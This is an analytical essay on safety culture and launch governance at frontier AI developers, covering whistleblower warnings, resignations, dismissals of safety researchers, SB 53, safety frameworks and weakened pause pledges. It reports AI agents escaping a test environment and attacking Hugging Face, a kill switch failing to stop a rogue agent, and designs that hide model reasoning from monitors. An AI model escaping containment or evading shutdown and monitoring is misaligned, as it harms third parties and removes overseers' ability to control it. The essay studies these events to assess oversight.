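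But other results fit their warning less well. In the randomised trial, hospitals that adopted the programme did better than the rest even though they had not invented it, so a package that includes work on culture can evidently succeed outside the place that developed it, at least sometimes. And most English units reached low infection rates through procedures and supplies, under pressure from above, while largely ignoring the culture measures. Kroll and colleagues are wary of fixes aimed at one component of a system, but chlorhexidine is such a fix and it works.

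Central lines are a favourable case, though. Doctors already knew the right procedure, and infections were common enough for a unit to count them every few months and see whether it was improving. Where both conditions hold, managers can make people safer without waiting for the culture to change. A frontier developer meets them for some of its hazards, such as staff who skip a required test or leave a system unsecured. It does not meet them when a model behaves unexpectedly, because no one has a checklist for that and the worst outcome might happen only once. The company then depends on people who notice something odd, report it and are listened to. Culture probably matters most in these cases, but nobody could run a trial like the English one on them.

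Kroll and colleagues describe an arrangement from the software industry that gives safety-minded staff some power. In site reliability engineering, which keeps large online services running, managers decide in advance how much failure they will tolerate. Once a service exceeds this "error budget", engineers can hold back new features. Senior managers can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately made difficult, and they must explain the decision afterwards.

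Kroll and colleagues think the arrangement works largely because leaders came to see a reputation for reliability as in the company's long-term interest. They think that where safety runs against a company's interests in both the short and the long term, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation. The English hospitals offer some support for this, since most units there were already cutting infections under government pressure before anyone came to change their culture.

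## Safety culture inside the leading AI companies

For an AI company, Reason's components of safety culture amount to whether staff report danger, whether they can do so safely, and whether the company changes anything as a result. Much of the public evidence concerns OpenAI. It comes largely from people who resigned or were fired and from employees who talked to reporters without permission, so it needs more careful handling than a hospital's infection counts.

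### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives that they were worried nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. This account comes from a New York Times investigation whose reporters saw the messages, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

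As the Times describes the exchange, the executives put the schedule first without arguing that the warning was wrong. That is hard to square with INSAG's "overriding priority" for safety, even allowing that executives at a large company receive many warnings and that it is easy to pick out the important one afterwards. As with the *Challenger* engineers, the warning reached the decision-makers but led to no action.

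An OpenAI spokesman told the Times that the company takes such reports seriously, has internal channels for them and needs to improve its security faster. In a letter of 29 October, twenty House Democrats complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier inquiry had left out the two employees' warnings, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

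OpenAI has changed its practices after failures. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during an internal trial in ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. In October the company also reported that its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead when engineers replayed the Hugging Face breach. That is a fairly easy test, because the engineers already knew what the attack looked like.

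There is decent evidence that OpenAI learns from failures, but in at least one case it did not act on a warning. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, thinks the company generally works this way.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

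Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces a passage from TechCrunch in which he argues that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", because the company finds out about some problems only when they happen. He adds that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. His examples include the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. If the trend continues, one of these failures could be an irreversible loss of control, leaving the company no chance to learn from it and try again.

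Robinson wants AI developers to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake does not lead to disaster. He asks companies to use the safety expertise that other industries have, and not to build significantly more capable systems until there is new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is looking. He blames the present approach on the temperament of people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

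The comparison with nuclear plants supports only part of this argument. Engineers can design backup systems for a reactor because they mostly understand how reactors fail. But Robinson said on Ezra Klein's podcast that with alignment, the problem of getting a model to do what its developers intend, "we don't know how". Redundancy can therefore strengthen the safeguards around a model, such as monitoring, containment and shutdown, but it can't make the model trustworthy. Aviation and nuclear power learned many of their lessons from accidents, and Robinson argues that AI developers should borrow those lessons before they have equally bad accidents of their own.

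OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to Mint. There is some evidence for the last claim, because OpenAI has accepted the expense of giving up a planned product. It cancelled the release of Astra 6.1 because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, as AFP reported in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

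### What iterative deployment means

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the company's reasons for iterative deployment. OpenAI used to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at all cognitive tasks, would arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, developers could only prepare by practising on weak systems and treating them with far more caution than they warranted, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially withheld the language model GPT-2. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it sees learning from the current system as the way to make the next one safe.

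Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in that document. Fortune (2025) reports his worry that the document inclined OpenAI to release a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. After Robinson's essay, Brundage said he regretted helping to spread the term. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the exchange in his newsletter, thezvi, along with a reply from an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon". Roon argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this through iterative deployment.

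Brundage answered that people use the term for very different things. He doesn't object to learning from experience what can only be learned that way, but he does object to shipping a product with known flaws, because this speeds up shipping without speeding up learning.

This distinction resolves much of the dispute. The unexpected failures of OpenAI's long-running model were new information, and the company found them during limited internal use. The monitoring gap that the two employees described was already known, so nobody learned anything from leaving it open until the attack happened. Even when a failure provides new information, roon's defence applies only if the company and the rest of the world can recover from it.

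Joshua Achiam of OpenAI accepted the core of Robinson's critique. He agreed that AI developers have not adopted enough of the professional safety engineering used in other fields, and said that practices that worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. He also described Robinson as sober and unideological. These concessions are useful because Achiam had little to gain by making them.

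Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI's safety culture is broken, but thinks that even the culture Robinson wants would be too weak. In his view, careful engineering against ordinary failures was what the industry needed six months earlier, and it will not be enough for systems much more intelligent than people. He also rejects Robinson's concession that the need for this kind of care is new. Both think rules alone are not enough, in Mowshowitz's case because a company determined to get round a rule will find a way.

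Brundage and Mowshowitz both say the trouble extends beyond OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic works hard at its safety culture and that this shows when he talks to its technical staff. But he has also met people there who expect to muddle through because they consider themselves better at operations than their rivals. These are one writer's impressions from conversations, and Anthropic's staff may talk differently to him than to each other.

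### Other departures

Robinson called his own resignation "something of a cliché". The best-known precedent is Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work and resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his complaint that the company had put product launches ahead of safety culture.

Several more people left in 2026, for quite different reasons:

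- Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He gave no specific reason, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.
- Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, left the same month over advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reports her fear that the company would soon abandon its promises to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers.
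- Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned in September. He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models.

These cases are weak evidence against the companies' safety cultures. Hitzig objected to a business model, and Coxon objected to the race itself, which a company with excellent internal habits could still be part of. Sharma's letter is too vague to count for much either way.

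Leike and Robinson both said that the rush to release products had crowded out safety work, even though they left more than two years apart and Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction. Their accounts are not fully independent, since they overlapped at OpenAI for about a year and Robinson knew what earlier leavers had said. Together, they still make it harder to attribute the complaint to a brief bad period or one manager's disappointment.

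### Three dismissals and two explanations

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Much of what happened before the firings is undisputed. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had worked on a 2025 paper about chain-of-thought monitoring, which means looking for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing new designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Balesni argued inside OpenAI for an industry agreement against designs that hide a model's reasoning. Korbak was on the team OpenAI assigned to help METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigate the Hugging Face attack, and he complained internally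 that METR would not get enough access. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to help with the logs.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the leaker. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, the company called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

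OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation found misconduct beyond what the researchers had described in public. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of honest mistakes. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company has not published the details.

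The researchers say that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. Two of the three linked their dismissal to their dealings with outside evaluators:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him he had breached its trust by contacting a third party through unsanctioned channels. But talking to METR was his job, as he pointed out in remarks carried by Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.
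- Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. He believes the company fired him for talking too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang says OpenAI gave her a different explanation, accusing her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she later opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection unclear.

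Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI is asking the public to believe in further misconduct that nobody outside can check, though it may have good legal reasons not to publish evidence against former staff. Korbak calls the disappearing-message setting basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is plausible, but the senders can't use messages that have disappeared to clear themselves.

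The company has had such disputes before. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the company was really punishing him for taking security concerns to its board. Aschenbrenner's case makes the three researchers' story somewhat more believable. But a company with valuable secrets, whose safety staff regularly talk to outsiders, would probably have disputes like these even if it always acted in good faith.

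What the remaining employees believe about the dismissals may matter more for safety culture than who is right. Reason's "just" culture requires staff to know the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. In an open letter reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the fired researchers wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time" and that their former colleagues no longer knew where they stood. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He isn't a neutral witness, but such fear would be a natural response to dismissals that the company has not explained.

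The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz makes the fair point that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and that only clear rules and actions that require sacrifice will reassure anyone. Anthropic's agreement with METR contains the kind of rule the researchers wanted. Anthropic employees should share information with METR's staff, except in certain categories such as model architectures.

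OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm a finding. The rule keeps gossip out of the published reports, but an employee who is the only witness to a problem depends on OpenAI to confirm the account.

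### Where staff can take a concern

The law treats employees who report a danger to a manager or a regulator differently from those who report it to an outside evaluator or a newspaper. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

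Large frontier developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and must normally share reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

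These rules help with warnings like the one the two OpenAI employees sent, if their jobs and the danger they described meet the act's definitions. They do much less for someone in Korbak's position, because METR and Redwood are not government authorities and the act does not protect messages to them. An engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety must rely on other laws, such as California's general protection for employees who report lawbreaking.

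Contracts can also keep people quiet after they leave. From at least 2019 until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifetime promises not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. The practice became public after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and told Kelsey Piper of Vox about it. OpenAI then said it would drop these terms and release most former employees from them.

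Given this history, the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were content. Some of the increase in public criticism since then may have come from people being free to speak, rather than from the culture getting worse.

In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal conduct. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous channels, and not punish people who go public after those channels have failed. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited such warnings from OpenAI's staff in a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's priorities. SB 53 later met part of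 the request by protecting people who report serious danger even when the company has broken no other law, but it does not protect them if they go public.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of several leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang later counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, and guessed that they came from about 8 to 10 percent of all staff at the frontier companies, which implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

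If the guess is close, a lot of people have criticised the pace of their own industry. But the letter does not measure safety climate. Someone could trust their own employer completely and still want governments to slow every company down, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the idea of pacing in September. The letter might also miss employees who think their company is reckless but are too nervous to sign. Nor does the total show whether one company's staff are more worried than another's.

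In a safety climate survey, all employees would anonymously answer the same questions every year. These could include whether anything changed the last time they reported a problem, whether a launch date has ever cut short a test they thought necessary, and whether they would tell an outside assessor something that embarrassed their manager. The answers would be most useful if several companies used the same questions and published how many people responded.

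Such a survey would still have the weakness seen in the English hospitals, where most staff thought their own unit was typical. AI researchers may judge their own workplace a little better, because some of them, like Coxon, have worked at more than one of these companies. Anonymity would be a harder problem, because employees who have just heard that security staff examined their colleagues' personal phones may not believe that a questionnaire is private.

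### How much weight testimony can bear

The number of public resignations doesn't show how common concern about safety is, because people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. Suppose two companies each have 5,000 staff. At the first, 100 people think the safety culture is broken, and one in ten of them resigns and says so in public. At the second, 2,000 people think so, but only one in 200 of them resigns publicly. Each company has ten public resignations, although concern is twenty times as common at the second. Resignations also change who is left to survey. If the most worried people leave, survey results could improve even as the safety culture gets worse.

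Everyone who knows a company well has something at stake. Current employees have salaries, shares and friends to protect, and fired ones have reputations to restore. Writers such as Mowshowitz have more freedom, but they depend on whoever chooses to talk to them. All this testimony still has some value, but more weight should go to statements that go against the speaker's own interests, such as Achiam's, and to claims that someone else can check.

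The two employees' emails are the best evidence because they were written before the accident and the reporters read them. Robinson's claim that the whole culture is broken is much harder to verify, even though he was well placed to judge.

Comparing companies on the basis of testimony is especially risky, because open criticism can be a sign of a healthy culture. On 11 September, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Readers could reasonably have counted that in OpenAI's favour, but less than three weeks later he had lost his job. If a company's staff never complain in public, the company may be safer than OpenAI, or its staff may be more afraid to speak.

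The companies' own records would be better evidence than any of this. An assessor could review every safety concern that staff raised in a year, note how long managers took to answer each one, and count how many led to a change before anything went wrong.

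## Who decides, who checks and who can stop a launch

The effect of a warning depends on who has the power to act on it. A company's decision rights determine who may approve a launch, whom that person must consult first, and who can overrule the decision. The leading AI developers publish some of these rights in their safety frameworks, so outsiders can study the rules without relying on anyone's testimony, but they can rarely see whether a company follows them.

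### Three lines of defence

Banks and insurers commonly divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The first line is the risk owners, the people whose work creates the risk, such as traders in a bank. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits, advise the risk owners and challenge their decisions. The third is the internal auditors, who report to the board instead of to management and check whether everyone else is doing what they claim to do.

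At an AI developer, the risk owners are the teams that train and sell models and the executives who approve each launch. The challengers would review the tests for dangerous capabilities and tell those executives when the safeguards are too weak. Internal auditors would examine matters on which neither group can judge itself, such as whether the reported tests used the final version of the model, whether anyone moved a threshold after seeing the results, and how often executives went against the advice they received.

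A company can have all three lines and still manage risk badly. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk department, but the bank's management changed the assumptions in an interest-rate risk model after it produced an unwelcome result. Challengers are useful only if they can report such results without endangering their jobs. A safety engineer who sits in a product team and gets a bonus when the product ships is in practice a risk owner.

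In August 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had prepared for catastrophic risks, and moved its safety work closer to the risk owners. The news site CTech, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company divided the team's duties among existing groups, with different teams handling cybersecurity and biological risks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the change would integrate safety more deeply with research and model development. He has a point, because people who work beside the engineers hear about problems sooner. But moving safety work into the development teams also makes the company more dependent on whatever separate body is left to challenge them.

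### One launch decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the role of the company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The framework covers three kinds of capability that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of capability has a High threshold and a Critical one. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help.

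Suppose OpenAI wants to launch a model that is good at hacking. Staff first run automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might get past the refusals. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, perhaps by outside experts.

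If the group finds that the model is High, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that these protections work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of launch, such as one limited to trusted customers.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and reverse the decision.

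A launch can go ahead despite bad test results or contrary advice in several ways:

- **Judgement.** Test scores inform the finding that a model has crossed a threshold, but the group also weighs all the other evidence. This is sensible, because tests can be faulty, but it means that no score stops a launch by itself.
- **Appointments.** Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group.
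- **Override.** Leadership can reject the group's recommendation. It can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".
- **Silence from the board.** The board committee may reverse a launch but does not have to approve it. If its members do nothing, the launch proceeds.
- **Amendment.** Changes to the framework go through the same procedure, so the executives whom a rule constrains can also approve its replacement.

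The framework requires a High model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before launch, but the executives decide whether the safeguards are sufficient and may accept whatever risk remains. In terms of the three lines, the Safety Advisory Group challenges the risk owners, who appoint it and can overrule it.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommend taking away leadership's power to override the group. But a chief executive who cannot overrule a committee has a strong motive to fill it with agreeable people, and after a disaster it would be harder to say who was responsible. These are good arguments against an absolute veto, but OpenAI could still make overriding harder by requiring executives to give written reasons and notify the board committee before they launch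 against advice. Software companies similarly make managers explain why they ignored an error budget. The framework requires OpenAI to record the group's reasoning, and staff can ask for a summary of its recommendation. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for major launches, but it has no express duty to disclose that leadership rejected the group's advice.

OpenAI's rules for Critical models also apply during development. The company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In November it released another model with that rating to a small group of vetted customers, according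 to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, but the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest one published. OpenAI may well have set Critical standards in other documents. Someone who has only the framework, though, can't tell what those standards are or whether GPT-6 Astra met them.

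### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives more power to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, this officer approved relevant training and launch decisions and made sure the policy had enough resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how reports on capabilities and safeguards went to the officer and the chief executive. The two shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before a launch went ahead.

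Anthropic's officer approves launches and so has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, but it is less clear that the officer's role is to challenge launches. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the position belonged to the first line or the second. They also found no standing committee at Anthropic to advise the two decision-makers. However, staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about the officer's conduct to the board.

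Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3 relies on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports. It no longer includes a promise to pause unilaterally, so whoever decides on a launch has more discretion than before. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still call the framework comparatively detailed and credit its commitment to outside audits, but they want Anthropic to restore the pause commitment.

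Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers a broad range of risks. Among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, only DeepMind covered all four of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. But version 3 of the framework identifies the decision-makers only as "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not work out which body, if any, can halt a launch independently of the executives. A company of Google's size surely has internal procedures for approving a launch, which may be good. But if DeepMind launched a model against internal advice, nobody outside could say that it had broken its own rules, because it has not published a rule on whose advice counts.

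### What experts recommended and what companies wrote down

Few of these governance ideas are new. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what developers of very advanced AI should do. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports that the 51 who replied agreed on average with each of the 50 proposed practices. Ninety-eight percent at least somewhat agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models. The list also included appointing a chief risk officer and setting up a board risk committee and an internal audit team.

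The high agreement is less impressive than it looks because the organisers chose whom to invite, nearly half of those invited did not reply, and nobody had to choose between the practices or say what they would give up for them. The survey is best read as a record of what informed people thought reasonable before most developers had published a framework.

Stelling and colleagues' study helps show how much of this advice companies adopted, at least on paper. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a research organisation that evaluates AI companies' risk management. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. Their 65 criteria came from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process, and these four groups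 carry equal weight. Scores on each criterion could range from 0, for no mention, to 100 percent, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases like "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it.

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 percent for Anthropic. OpenAI scored 33 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best provision already written for each criterion would score 54 percent.

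The results for governance are the most relevant here. Most companies explained reasonably well how they decide whether to launch, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent on this criterion. They did much worse on who checks the decision:

- Eight companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic scored above 25 percent.
- Only G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had a proper management committee for risk.
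- Seven companies, including OpenAI, scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft came top with 50 percent.
- OpenAI scored 90 percent for its advisory committee but 50 percent for that committee's ability to challenge management, partly because leadership can decide without it.

The companies have mostly described the first line of defence. A few have described a second, and hardly any a third. The four outside assessors that OpenAI signed up in November 2026 could fill part of the gap. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their assignments concern models, monitoring and tests, whereas an internal auditor would also examine how executives reached a launch decision.

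Combined, the best governance provisions from across the twelve companies would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20. For risk analysis, the figures are 39 and 17. Stelling and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the difference. Developers may not yet know how to measure some AI risks properly, but they could adopt the internal auditors and risk committees that other industries have had for decades.

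The scores are based on published documents, so a company with excellent unpublished procedures would do badly, while one that ignores its own policy could do well. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had promised to share its test results. Who did the scoring is another reason for caution. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third, and the benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of Stelling's co-authors. Stelling and colleagues disclose the work for G42 and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check any of them.

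### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged the experts' grades. No company scored above a C+ overall.

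The governance grades, from the Future of Life Institute's summary, appear below beside the governance scores for the five companies that both groups assessed.

| Company | Governance score, Stelling and colleagues | Governance grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D- |
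| Z.ai | Not scored | F |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | F |

Both groups put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they rank the other three companies in opposite orders. Their different methods probably explain much of the disagreement. xAI's framework makes some good promises, including protection for whistleblowers, and these earn points from anyone who takes the text at face value. The institute's reviewers also considered what the company does in practice, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Readers can therefore reasonably trust the order of the top two and treat the rest as uncertain.

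The index has weaknesses. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether the seven reviewers agreed. Four companies did not answer the survey and all four did badly on governance, though Z.ai answered and still received an F. The evidence stops before the attack on Hugging Face in July. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Such reviewers may grade more harshly, though this would lower all the companies' grades more than it would change their ranking.

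Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models, told Axios that the index penalises its approach. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models, so they can build in the safety controls they need. It added that there is also a risk in letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on this.

This objection is fair for some indicators, since a company that doesn't run the model can't be expected to monitor its users. It is weak on governance, because Mistral still decides whether to publish the weights and can't withdraw them afterwards. An irreversible launch needs a clear decision-maker, and someone to challenge that person, at least as much as a reversible one. Stelling and colleagues also list Mistral among six companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not done so.

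### How the pledges to pause weakened

The early frameworks got much of their force from each company's promise to stop developing or deploying a model if it became dangerous before adequate safeguards were in place. Such a promise matters most when keeping it is expensive. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn theirs by mid-2026.

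OpenAI changed its rule for releasing models in April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the change more broadly, reporting that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", and that it would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

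Google DeepMind's version 3 lets the company justify a launch by how much risk it adds compared with competitors' models, without the list of conditions that OpenAI sets. The previous version had no such provision. DeepMind also made some thresholds vaguer. One had given the example of a model that could double the pace of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024, but the new wording mentions only "historical rates". Anthropic removed its unilateral pledge in 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

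The companies' main reason for not pausing unilaterally is that their rivals might continue. They argue that a pause would then make nobody safer, because the dangerous capability would still arrive, perhaps only months later, and a less careful company would take the lead. They also argue that the company that paused would lose revenue, staff and influence.

This argument works fairly well for deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will choose whichever model is easiest to abuse, so strict safeguards on one model achieve less when a similar model has weak ones. The argument works badly when the danger comes from the model itself. If a rival's AI agents sometimes escape their test environment, that doesn't make OpenAI's agents safer, and there are now two sources of accidents instead of one.

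Even for misuse, the argument can gradually lower standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards let through 1 in 100 dangerous requests and a rival's let through 20 in 100. OpenAI could loosen its safeguards until they let through 19 in 100 and still be "more protective". The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI's leadership would decide whether that condition was met. If several developers reason this way, each can cite the others to justify loosening its own safeguards, and Stelling and colleagues warn that all of them could end up with lower standards.

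Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the institute's reviewers, accuses the companies of planning to release systems even when that is demonstrably unsafe. His accusation goes further than OpenAI's text, which permits an adjustment only if it adds little risk. Anthropic's leaders have given up a unilateral pledge while calling for a coordinated slowdown. These positions are consistent, because the belief that pausing alone is useless would lead to both. But Anthropic withdrew the pledge because of competitive pressure, which the pledge was supposed to withstand, and this makes future promises less credible.

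Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic explained its change at length, but they found little explanation for other revisions. A draft of xAI's framework had included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final version of the framework, published a month later, no longer contained them. xAI may have had a good reason, but from outside it looks as though the company dropped the thresholds because its model had exceeded them.

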